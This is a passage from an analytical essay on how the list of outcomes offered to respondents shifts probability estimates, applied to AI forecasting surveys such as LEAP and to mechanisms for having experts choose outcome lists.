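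To test whether the which-one wording simply makes any event seem less likely, the researchers asked how likely it was that the hottest day would fall between Monday and Friday. An even split over seven days gives this a probability of 5/7, or 71%, while an even split between yes and no gives 50%. The average answer was 61% with the yes-or-no wording and 72% with the which-one wording, so the which-one wording could raise an estimate as well as lower it.

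The wording of a question also changed people's estimates when they had some information about the case. In one question, K.T. had applied to a company that would hire 10 of its 100 applicants. Participants read part of a recommendation letter that described her as bright and hard-working but somewhat set in her ways. Their median estimate of her chances was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested that each applicant had the same one-in-ten chance.

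People in the hottest-day studies had to imagine the list of events, whereas professional assessors usually write it down. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, note that one of the most popular ways to collect probabilities is to name a complete set of mutually exclusive events and ask for the probability of each. They found that these probabilities lean towards an even spread over the listed events. Suleymanov counts decision analysts among the groups who show the effect, so knowing how to elicit probabilities doesn't prevent it.

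### Two formulas for the pull towards equality

The simplest model of this is a weighted average, which *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) uses to study how to reduce the effect:

reported probability = (1 − w) × belief + w/n

Here n is the number of options and w is the strength of the pull towards an even split, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (the person ignores their own belief). If someone believes an event has a 10% chance and w is 0.3, they will report 22% on a list of two options, 17% on a list of three and 13% on a list of five. On a list of ten they will report 10%, because their belief matches the even split. The pull raises probabilities below 1/n and lowers those above it.

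The difference between a person's answers to two lists doesn't depend on what the person believes. Going from two options to five changes the answer by w × (1/2 − 1/5), or 9 points when w is 0.3, whether the person believes the probability is 10% or 60%. This makes w easy to estimate from an experiment with two randomly assigned groups, even if nobody knows what the participants believe.

Suleymanov's model starts from the idea that people want to report something close to their belief but would also rather not commit themselves. It measures commitment by entropy, a quantity that is highest when the probabilities are equal. The person chooses the answer that minimises

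λ × (distance from their belief) + (1 − λ) × (distance from an even split)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The solution is to raise each belief to the power λ and rescale the results so that they add up to 100%:

reported probability of A = belief(A)^λ / sum of belief^λ over all the options

When λ is 1, people report what they believe, and when it is 0, they split probability evenly among the options. For values up to 1, the model is a special case of support theory in which the support for an event is the person's belief raised to the power λ.

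With λ at about 0.58, this model turns a belief of 10% into 22% on a two-way list, as the weighted average does. On longer lists, the result also depends on how the person divides the other 90%. The table compares an even split with one that gives 1% to every alternative except one, which gets the rest.

| Number of options | Weighted average, w = 0.3 | Entropy model, other 90% divided evenly | Entropy model, extra options at 1% each |
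|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 17% | 17% | 21% |
| 5 | 13% | 14% | 19% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 15% |

In the weighted-average model, an absurd option takes as much probability from the other options as a serious one does, whereas in the entropy model it takes less. An experimenter could therefore tell the models apart by adding outcomes that hardly anyone believes in.

Suleymanov tested the entropy model on data from an experiment about coin flips by Benjamin and colleagues, where the correct probabilities are known. With a single value of λ, the model fitted the answers better overall than the assumption that people report the true probabilities, but it fitted some lists worse. Suleymanov then let λ vary from list to list, reasoning that people can be more confident about some divisions than others, and the fit became quite good. If λ can vary, however, an analyst has to assume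 something about it to infer someone's beliefs from their answers. Suleymanov assumes that it is the same for every two-way list.

Neither formula explains every result in this literature. The weighted average, for example, predicts too small a drop for the students who saw shortened fault trees. Starting, ignition, mischief and "all other problems" are four of the seven options on the full tree, so an even split gives them 57% together. On the shortened tree, all of those causes belong under one option out of four, which gets 25%. Even if the students had ignored their beliefs completely, the total for these causes should have fallen by only 32 points, but it fell by 33 for one shortened tree and 38 for the other. The students gave the battery several times as much probability as mischief, so they clearly did not ignore their beliefs. They must also have forgotten some of the missing causes,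 or interpreted the remaining headings broadly enough to include them.

### A larger test of the hottest-day studies

The Fox and Rottenstreich studies described here were small, with 42 to 144 people each. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans recruited online. They randomly assigned 300 people to the yes-or-no wordings and 303 to the which-one wordings, and everyone answered every question. They replaced General Motors with IBM because General Motors had left the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies. They also told people how many teams were in the lacrosse league.

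The last column of the table estimates w by dividing the gap between the two averages by the gap between the two even splits. This estimate assumes that everyone thought of the list their wording suggested.

| Event | Even split suggested by each wording | Average, yes-or-no wording | Average, which-one wording | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% | 0.15 |
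| Michigan wins the lacrosse scoring title | 50% or 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.08 |
| IBM is the best performer in the Dow tomorrow | 50% or 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% | 0.04 |
| The hottest day is a weekday | 50% or 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% | 0.47 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% or 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% | 0.31 |

All five gaps are in the direction Fox and Rottenstreich predicted. The effects for Sunday, the weekdays and K.T. are clear. The lacrosse effect is borderline, since it was significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.021) but not in a comparison of averages (p = 0.075). The IBM effect could easily be due to chance.

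The two wordings of the IBM question may have produced similar answers because people thought of all 30 companies either way. About 41% of people gave IBM a probability between 0% and 8%, close to the even split of 1 in 30, and this share was the same for both wordings. Fewer than 10% answered close to one half. Among people who saw the IBM question first, the averages for the two wordings were further apart, at 21.9% and 13.9%. Perhaps people learned to count the options from the other questions. But this was a follow-up analysis of a subset, and Ding and Feldman concluded that question order probably had very little influence.

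The study of decisions also failed to replicate. In the original, people chose between $10 for certain and $50 if a particular share beat every other in the Dow, and 23% took the gamble with the yes-or-no wording, compared with 11% for the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21.0% and 23.8%, a small difference in the opposite direction. Fox and Rottenstreich had paid some randomly chosen participants according to their choices, while Ding and Feldman paid everyone a fixed amount, so a lack of real stakes might explain the failure. The original result may also have been a fluke, since it was only just significant on a one-sided test.

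Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies found an effect, a standard they had set in advance. They had not decided how to count a study whose three questions disagreed, and after seeing the data they settled on two out of three as enough. The effects were also generally smaller than in the original. The gap for Sunday was 0.25 standard deviations, compared with about 0.55 for the original's three questions together, and the gap for weekdays was 0.48, compared with 0.87. Only the gap for K.T. was close to the original, at 0.40 compared with 0.47. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, recommended the work after peer review and counted two null results among its eleven comparisons with the original, although Ding and Feldman's own table has three.

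The replication also asked everyone for the probability that each event would not happen. For every question, the two answers added up to between 93% and 103% on average, and only the which-one version of the IBM question clearly differed from 100%. This supports support theory's prediction that the two probabilities add up to 100%, although people gave the two answers one after the other and could easily have adjusted them to do so.

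### Knowledge, feedback and money

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* compared experts with lay people on shortened fault trees. Those who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for the missing branches, which agrees with the mechanics' results. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that grouping had a weaker effect on people with more relevant experience, and on people whose preferences were stronger or came to mind more easily. Its studies were about dividing money and choosing things to consume, so they offer only indirect evidence that experience improves probability judgments.

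General skill with numbers does not reliably prevent errors in judging probability. Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional options traders to price two kinds of gamble. When the traders knew the probabilities, they priced the gambles at their expected value. When the outcome depended on future share prices and they had to judge the probabilities themselves, their prices broke the standard rules. Fox, Rogers and Tversky attributed this to the traders judging the parts of an event to have a higher total probability than the whole. The traders could evidently do the arithmetic, but they made errors when judging the probabilities that went into it.

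Changing the form of the answer doesn't reliably remove the distortion either. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people gave a lower and an upper probability, and their ranges still moved with the list of options. In principle, they could have expressed their ignorance with a wide range that didn't depend on the list. Tversky and Koehler found less distortion when they asked for frequencies instead of probabilities. But people in the earlier fault-tree study also gave frequencies, estimating how many of every 100 failures each branch caused, and the effect was one of the largest in this literature.

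Market prices also appear to show partition dependence, even though an informed trader can profit by correcting a wrong price. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) found prices consistent with it in all four of their studies, which included laboratory experiments, horse races and markets in which people traded on the future values of economic statistics. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, the traders included well-informed professionals at major financial institutions, and the racing data covered nine years.

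Markets outside the laboratory are weaker evidence than experiments because nobody assigned the lists of outcomes at random. Bettors may overrate long shots for reasons unrelated to the number of horses, which would also push prices towards equality. Sonnemann and colleagues accept that a specialised theory might explain any one of their studies, but argue that no alternative explains all four.

Such a bias could survive because most forecasting questions appear on only one list. If the same event trades on two lists at different prices, a trader can buy it at the lower price, sell it at the higher one and make a guaranteed profit. If it trades on only one list, a trader who thinks the price is too high has to bet against it and risk losing.

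Quick feedback may not remove the pattern. Bettors in the racing data learn the result within minutes and can bet again the same afternoon, yet the pattern was still visible over nine years. But bettors come and go, and seeing which horse won doesn't show them that the length of the list affected their estimates. A proper test of feedback would show people their own answers to both lists.

### What this implies for forecasts about AI

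The evidence so far comes from questions about cars, weather, sport, jobs and markets, so applying it to AI is an inference. The AI Impacts surveys don't test it directly because they changed several things at once. A direct test would ask the same question about AI and change only the list of alternatives.

The options shown may have a substantial effect on AI forecasts. Forecasters of AI have few past cases from which to work out frequencies, and they may wait years to learn whether they were right. A questionnaire also lists its options explicitly, whereas the hottest-day wordings only implied them, and many people ignored the implication. On the other hand, many AI forecasters have thought about their subject for years and already have a figure in mind, which should weaken the effect. The results from the mechanics, who also knew their subject well, suggest that such knowledge wouldn't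 remove it.

The replication's estimates of w run from 0.04 to 0.47, so replacing a two-way list with a five-way one would change the reported probability of a fixed event by roughly 1 to 14 points. On a three-way list, such as the scenarios LEAP gives its panel, the even split is 33%, and a forecaster with a w of 0.3 who believes an outcome has a 10% chance would report 17%.

Even a weak pull can greatly change the forecast for an unlikely event. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe by some date and answers a yes-or-no question. With the smallest w in the replication, 0.04, the weighted average gives 3%. With a w of 0.3, it gives nearly 16%. The entropy model, set to match the weighted average with a w of 0.3 at a belief of 10%, gives 6.5%. None of the experiments above tested beliefs as low as 1%, and the formulas give such different results there that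 neither is a safe basis for correcting a published forecast. Both are still a reason to be wary when people with little information answer a yes-or-no question about a rare disaster with a probability of several percent.

The effect occurs even when people know every possible outcome in advance. In a series of coin flips, the possible numbers of heads and their probabilities are known, but Benjamin's participants still gave answers that depended on how the experimenters grouped those numbers. Someone forecasting a score on a fixed set of AI tests may likewise give "above 80%" a higher probability when the only alternative is "80% or below" than when the lower scores are split into four bands.

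## Choosing the list of outcomes

A forecaster who knows that a list of alternatives can shift people's answers still has to decide which list to use. In 2025 the organisers of LEAP, the expert panel on AI, chose a list with three entries. One critic objected to the entries, and another to how the organisers had interpreted the answers.

### LEAP's three scenarios

The organisers wrote descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. These are some of the main differences between them:

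| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person about 8 hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people make nearly all the breakthroughs | Automated laboratories help to make rapid advances | Years of research in months, weeks or days |
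| Robots | Can unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Can do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI systems can do, regardless of how widely they are adopted. An AI system counts as having an ability if it is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's pay for the same amount of time.

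In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), panelists estimated what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each description (slow, moderate or rapid progress) as the one "best matching the general level of AI progress". The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. That leaves 49% for moderate, because each person's three answers had to add up to 100%.

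### Whether the slowest option was slow enough

Yarrow Bouchard (2025) argued in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that even the slow scenario contains a great deal of progress. Besides the software jobs, it includes AI that matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour and makes songs as good as a major record label's. Bouchard called this "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Someone who expected AI to stall had no scenario that matched their view. Bouchard would have made the lowest option a future with little or no progress, and worried that the progress described in the existing options had anchored respondents, raising the amount they expected.

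Connacher Murphy, who helped write the LEAP report, replied under Bouchard's post that respondents only had to predict the best match. If AI made less progress than the slow scenario describes, slow would still be the closest of the three. On this reading the options do form a partition, apart from ties. Murphy also defended the short list as a compromise. A longer list would cover more futures but take longer to read, and tired respondents give worse answers. Murphy saw LEAP as a portfolio in which other questions covered the extremes.

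LEAP's three scenarios each cover five kinds of ability: research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics. If each ability can progress slowly, moderately or rapidly, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so any short list of scenarios will leave most of them out. If research progresses rapidly and robotics slowly, for example, panelists will have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each.

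The words "best matching" give every future a place on the list, but they also make the boundaries depend on the descriptions. Suppose slow progress is at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10, moderate is at 6 and rapid is at 9. Every future below 4.5 is then closest to slow. If the organisers replaced the slow description with a near-stall at 1, the boundary would move down to 3.5. Futures between 3.5 and 4.5 would now count as moderate, so a coherent forecaster would give slow a lower probability. An experiment that compared LEAP's list with Bouchard's preferred one would therefore mix the effect of anchoring with the effect of changing the event.

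A cleaner experiment would keep all three descriptions and give half the respondents a fourth option, "less progress than slow". This would split the slow option but leave the boundary between slow and moderate unchanged, so coherent forecasters would give moderate and rapid the same probabilities with either list. If the pull towards equal shares had a strength of 0.3, it would lower the probability of rapid progress by about 2.5 percentage points, because an equal share falls from 33% to 25%. Anchoring could lower it further if the new option reminded people that AI might stall.

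Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute that runs LEAP, doubted that the wording had much effect. Tereick argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more than 28% if they had thought it set a very high bar. Bouchard replied that the answers to one version of a question can't show how much its wording matters. If the slow scenario had received 95%, someone could have argued just as easily that the wording hadn't influenced respondents.

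Tereick's observation is evidence about what the panel believed, although Bouchard is right that measuring the effect takes at least two versions. If most panelists had shared Bouchard's view that the slow scenario was very unlikely to be reached by 2030, they would have expected nearly everyone to choose it as the closest match. Only an extremely strong anchoring effect could have lowered their answers to 28%.

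Bouchard also compared the scenario with a forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, where the median date for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the slow scenario describes less capable robots. They can make coffee and handle a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people and with occasional human guidance. A forecaster could therefore expect a reliable, general robot two years later without contradiction.

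The more serious problem may be that people understood the descriptions so differently. Murphy's replies mention panelists who thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025, the same scenario that Bouchard considered close to AGI. Two such people could expect the same AI systems in 2030 and still choose different options. Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion in the first version of their report by describing slow progress as a plateau "at close-to-current levels" in one place and as AI that is widely useful but not transformative in another. A reader who saw only the first description would think that experts gave a 28% chance to a near-stall, but the 28% also covers futures in which AI does half of all day-long freelance software jobs.

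### Why a predicted vote share is not a probability

The other objection would apply to any list, however well chosen. LEAP asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but the first version of the report said that the average expert saw a "23% chance" of rapid progress. Bouchard noticed the difference, and a blogger who writes under the name titotal worked out the consequences. titotal (2025), in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*, separates three questions that the report had treated as one:

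- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

LEAP asked the third question, but a footnote in the report described something closer to the second, and the main text presented the answers as if they were about the first.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, there is a 90% chance that the panel will pick "rapid". If it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance that the panel will pick it by mistake. The probability that the panel picks "rapid" is

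0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

or about 36%, compared with a 23% belief in rapid progress itself. The extra 13 points come from expecting a fallible panel. If the panel were wrong 10% of the time in either case, the answer would be 28%.

The same calculation works for vote shares, if 90% and 20% are the shares of panelists the forecaster expects to choose "rapid" in each case. In general,

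expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the forecaster's probability of rapid progress, a is the share that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it if it didn't. Rearranging this gives the belief behind a reported share:

p = (expected share − b) / (a − b)

LEAP didn't ask its panelists for a or b, so nobody can do this calculation for them. The table shows how much the two assumptions matter for someone who reports the expert average of 23%.

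| Share choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing "rapid" if it doesn't | Probability of rapid progress behind a 23% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 80% | 5% | 24% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The reported 23% equals the forecaster's probability if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right, or if the panel's errors cancel out. If panelists expect a lot of disagreement in 2030, their answers for unlikely scenarios will be too high to read as probabilities. This looks like the pull towards equal shares, but even a perfectly coherent forecaster would show it.

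The best answer also depends on how the organisers score it. In titotal's example, the forecaster expects a 20% share in one case, which has a 77% probability, and a 90% share in the other. LEAP scores the squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average, 36%. If LEAP scored the absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because that share is more likely than not to be exactly right.

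Bouchard illustrates the difficulty with an Icelandic volcano. Someone who thinks it has a 51% chance of erupting by 2050 has to predict what percentage of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that it has erupted. The volcanologists will almost all agree, so Bouchard would answer 100%, or 0% if he thought the chance was 49%. Under squared-error scoring, the best answers are the person's own probabilities, 51% and 49%. A unanimous panel therefore causes no problem for someone who knows the scoring rule and reports the average they expect, but someone who predicts the most likely result will give a very different number.

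Probably few panelists worked through this. The question and its descriptions were three and a half pages long, and nothing at the end reminded people what they had to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who had answered the survey, later admitted that he had read the figures as probabilities. If some panelists answered one question and some another, nobody can tell what the average expert believed about rapid progress.

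The organisers asked about votes so that they could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but the panel's votes will be on record. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, gave titotal the example of a stubborn panelist, Bob, who will say that AI progress has been rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob to predict his colleagues' votes produces a more useful answer than asking for his own opinion.

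titotal replied that one number can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel completely, or may think the panel votes at random. The post recommends asking for the probability of each scenario directly, and adding one or two questions about the panel that the organisers can score later. This seems the better design, since it keeps the incentive and costs only a few more answers.

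### What the organisers corrected, and what has happened since

The organisers changed the wording in their report and in a post announcing it. The corrected text says that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger told titotal that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defence, though titotal points out that few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that the announcement had cited this question twice.

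The correction didn't change the list, and Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used it again in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which put the same three scenarios to economists and other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate 47.4% and rapid 14.0%. They were more cautious than LEAP's experts, even though the survey showed them roughly how LEAP's experts had answered. In February 2026 LEAP's panel answered a shortened version of the same survey, and its median economist gave rapid progress 20%, twice what the median economist in the original sample gave. Both groups were economists responding to the same list, so the gap must come from something else, such as who took part or when they answered.

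Karger and colleagues call their figures probabilities, but they asked participants how a panel of experts would judge the state of AI in 2030, so titotal's objection may apply to these figures too. The instructions did at least tell participants to allow for both uncertainty about AI and disagreement among the experts.

AI has already overtaken parts of the slow scenario. Commenting on titotal's post in December 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AI gaining the abilities in the slow scenario by the end of 2030 at well under 0.1%. By February 2026, AI's time horizon for software tasks, at 50% success, was about 12 hours. On such tasks, AI had passed the scenario's mark of half of all 8-hour freelance jobs nearly five years early. The comparison is inexact because freelance jobs can be messier than test tasks. For example, a client may be vague or change the requirements.

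The scenario's description of science, in which AI systems "rarely produce novel and feasible solutions to difficult problems", is also out of date. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published AI agents' solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

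The panel could still choose the slow scenario in 2030, because it also includes limited household robots and self-driving cars that can't go everywhere, and panelists may give these a lot of weight. But its description already understates what AI can do today in software and mathematics. Anyone who reuses the list needs to rewrite the slow scenario. This will move the boundary between slow and moderate, so they can't treat the new answers as a continuation of the old ones.

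### A graded scale and a list of worlds

LEAP's organisers also asked about AI's effect on society, using a list with more room for small effects. This list, the Technological Richter Scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, ranks technologies by their broad impact. It puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("technology of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("technology of the epoch").

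The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the panel's spring 2026 round, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 and below. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%. Murphy and colleagues report that in the 2025 round, experts gave a 16% chance that AI would be no more important than a "technology of the year" such as the video recorder. People who expect little from AI can say so on this scale, which LEAP's three scenarios didn't allow.

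Because the levels are in order, a reader can add the probabilities of neighbouring levels to get the probability of a meaningful event. The 2026 figures imply a 35% chance of level 9 or above, compared with 32% in 2025. The panel's membership changed in between, so the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times provide a better measure of the trend. In this group, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. By convention, these averages treat the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans, though no one has measured whether they are equal.

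The scale has drawbacks too. Its levels are vaguer than LEAP's scenarios, which at least mention dishwashers and eight-hour jobs. The published examples also vary. The 2025 report illustrates level 9 with the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, while the 2026 post uses agriculture. Because the scale measures impact, a low level could mean that AI stopped improving or that people didn't use it much.

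The scale also leaves out whether the impact is good or bad. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak drew up a list in 2023, in *Five Worlds of AI*, that does include this. They ask whether AI progress fizzles out, and if it doesn't, whether civilisation continues in a recognisable form and whether the result is good or bad:

| | Mostly good | Mostly bad |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation stays recognisable | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
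| Civilisation changes beyond recognition | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

In the fifth world, AI-Fizzle, AI progress runs out. In Singularia, AI solves humanity's problems and people flourish, while in Paperclipalypse, AI wipes out humanity. Both of these last two would presumably count as level 10 on the Technological Richter Scale. Someone deciding whether to slow down AI development would therefore learn very little from the 11% probability that experts gave level 10, because most of it could belong to either outcome.

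The five worlds have no single order, so an average of them would be meaningless, but a forecaster can merge them in more than one useful way. Adding the probabilities of Futurama and AI-Dystopia gives the probability that AI succeeds and civilisation stays recognisable. Adding those of AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse gives the probability that AI succeeds and things go badly. However, two of the three questions are matters of judgment. People who agree about every fact of life in 2040 might still disagree about whether they live in Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

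### Choosing a list for a decision

None of these lists is best for every purpose. A list meant to inform a decision should separate the futures in which the decision-maker would want to act differently. LEAP's slow scenario, for example, covers both a future in which AI stalls and one in which it becomes a useful assistant. A government planning for mass unemployment might do the same thing in either case, so it could leave them together, but someone deciding whether to build a data centre would want to know which one to expect. Whether Bouchard or Murphy was right about the lowest option therefore depends partly on who is using the forecast.

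The economic survey by Karger and colleagues suggests that a list of AI abilities may not be the best list of outcomes for economic policy. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year until 2030, or by 3.3% in the rapid scenario. But within that scenario, the middle 80% of the economists' combined forecasts ran from about 1.2% to 6.4%. Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI would improve. For a finance ministry, splitting the rapid scenario by how quickly businesses adopt AI could therefore be more useful than adding a fourth level of ability.

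Hudson and colleagues made this idea precise. In their example from earlier, a manager compares old software with a new version on four outcomes: exceeding the target (worth 10), meeting it (9), a minor failure (5) and a major failure (0). The manager treats merged outcomes as equally likely. The table shows how the manager chooses as the list gets shorter.

| List of outcomes | Expected value of keeping | Expected value of deploying | Manager's choice |
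|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 7.60 | 7.45 | Keep |
| Two good outcomes merged | 7.90 | 7.375 | Keep |
| Two good outcomes merged, two failures merged | 7.40 | 7.75 | Deploy |
| Everything merged | 6.00 | 6.00 | Keep, as the default in a tie |

Merging the two good outcomes changes the expected values but not the choice, so the manager doesn't need to distinguish between those outcomes. The choice reverses only when the failures are merged too.

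A manager could reasonably choose a short list in either of two ways. A cautious manager wants the shortest list that leads to a choice no further detail could overturn. In this example, that list has three entries: success, minor failure and major failure. A manager who only cares about making the right choice wants the shortest list that leads to the same decision as full information. Here, that list merges all the outcomes into one, and the manager keeps the old software only because the options tie. The choice is right, but the manager would have no way of knowing that, and the next piece of information could reverse it.

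The cautious manager's list isn't the only one that works. Merging "exceeds target" with "major failure" and leaving the other two outcomes separate also gives a choice that no further detail would change, with expected values of 7.60 for keeping and 6.20 for deploying. Few people would group the best outcome with the worst, so a list can be good enough for a decision and still be a confusing description of what might happen. This test alone is therefore not enough for choosing the outcomes in a published forecast with many different readers.

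### Getting experts to reveal the right list

The manager in the example would need the full list to work out the shortest one, which defeats the purpose, so in practice an expert would have to choose it. Once there is a list, a proper scoring rule can reward experts for giving honest probabilities. But Hudson and colleagues prove that no payment rule can reliably get a single expert to provide the right list unless the manager can specify in advance exactly how they would respond to every possible forecast.

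The argument starts with cases where the manager would make the same choice whatever the forecast, so no detail matters. The right list then has a single entry, "something happens". The expert will report that list only if it pays more than any longer one. But its probability is always 100%, so the payment can't depend on what the expert knows. The expert will therefore give the one-entry list every time, even when the missing details would have changed the decision, and the manager won't be able to tell the two kinds of case apart.

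Longer lists can also omit distinctions that matter to the decision. Suppose the new software had a 75% chance of exceeding its target and no chance of merely meeting it. Deploying it would then be worth 7.75, and the manager should do so. But the list with three entries would still show 75% success, 5% minor failure and 20% major failure. The manager wouldn't discover the omission by waiting to see what happens either, because they take only one of the two actions and never find out how the other would have gone.

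The solution is to bring in another expert who gains by exposing an omission. Call the two of them the proposer and the reviewer. The proposer offers a list. The reviewer can repeat it or split some of its entries, but can't merge any. Each list gets a simplicity score between 0 and 1, which is higher for shorter lists. The proposer's reward is

2 × simplicity of the proposer's list − simplicity of the reviewer's list

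with a penalty of 4 if the reviewer's splits change the manager's decision. The reviewer's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

Suppose that lists with one, two, three and four entries have simplicity scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. If the proposer offers only "success" and "failure", the manager would deploy the new software, but the reviewer splits "failure" into minor and major, and the manager keeps the old system instead. The proposer gets 1.4 − 0.4 − 4 = −3.0 and the reviewer gets 3.0. If the proposer offers success, minor failure and major failure, no split can change the decision, so the reviewer does best by repeating the list, and the proposer gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Offering all four outcomes earns the proposer only 0.1. The proposer therefore chooses three entries, which is what the cautious manager wanted.

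Hudson and colleagues add another turn for a manager who only wants the list that leads to the right choice. In this turn, the proposer can respond to the reviewer by splitting outcomes further. The proposer can now safely offer the one-entry list. If the reviewer splits it into success and failure, which would make the manager deploy, the proposer can split "failure" and return the manager to the original decision. The reviewer can foresee this, so it has no reason to object.

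The proof depends on strong assumptions. It requires both experts to have the same information and beliefs, care only about their reward, and know how the manager will respond to any forecast. The manager must also be able to understand a detail once somebody points it out. Two human experts on AI rarely share the same beliefs, so a reviewer might change the manager's decision by introducing a mistaken probability. A more elaborate version scores the experts' predictions as well as their lists, but still assumes that they hold the same beliefs.

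The assumption makes more sense for AI systems, which are Hudson and colleagues' main concern, because one model can play both roles. In one of their experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose tests to help a weaker model decide which of two computer programs was better. Each test divides the possible programs into those that pass and those that fail, so adding a test refines the partition. Claude provided nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for them, and just under 2 when the prompt insisted on simplicity and relevance, but the weaker model made worse decisions with the shorter lists. Prompts that explained the reward rules and told Claude to maximise its score combined short lists with correct decisions better than the ordinary prompts did.

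The result is encouraging, but the game stopped after the opening move, so no reviewer challenged Claude's list. The task was also much easier than forecasting. The researchers could check which program was correct, whereas someone who asks for a list of outcomes for AI in 2040 will wait years to learn whether it left out anything important. A reviewer can also only split entries using distinctions they know about, so a possibility that neither expert has thought of will stay hidden inside one of the entries or the catch-all.

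### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

A forecaster with no particular decision in mind may want to know which nearer events to watch to learn about a distant one, such as a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute that runs LEAP has developed a method for this called conditional trees. Experts suggest events that would greatly change their view of the distant outcome. They then estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the distant outcome would be if that event did or didn't happen. They extend the tree by adding questions that would matter after each answer.

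Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The table compares three invented questions about what will happen by 2030. One way to measure a question's value is to square the change in the forecaster's probability after each possible answer, then average the squares, weighted by how likely each answer is. This average is how much the forecaster expects the answer to improve their Brier score, a common scoring rule based on squared errors.

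| Question | Chance of "yes" | Probability of catastrophe after "yes" | Probability of catastrophe after "no" | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important and uncertain | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.0100 |
| Uncertain but hardly relevant | 50% | 12% | 8% | 0.0004 |
| Dramatic but very unlikely | 0.1% | 90% | 9.9% | 0.0006 |

The first question is about 25 times as valuable as the second, even though the second is harder to predict. A question about the next model's score on a popular test may attract many forecasters and still belong in the second row. A "yes" to the third question would change the forecaster's mind almost completely, but the answer will almost certainly be "no", which would barely change their view.

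The method could also have helped in the argument over LEAP. Bouchard found the panelists' written reasons more interesting than their percentages. One panelist had relied on the growth of METR's time horizon, which Bouchard doesn't regard as significant evidence about AGI. Someone building a conditional tree would ask both Bouchard and the panelist what they would expect to see by 2028 if they were wrong. They may well choose different events, so a list of questions based on one group's doubts may be of little use to that group's critics.

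Conditional trees also rely on people predicting how they would react to news, which they may get wrong. A large change in a forecast also doesn't always change a decision. In the example, the answer to the first question moves the forecast from 10% to either 30% or 5%. A regulator who would require safety tests at any risk above 2% would require them after either answer and could leave the question out, but a regulator with a threshold of 20% would need to ask it.

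## Choosing the unit in which progress is measured

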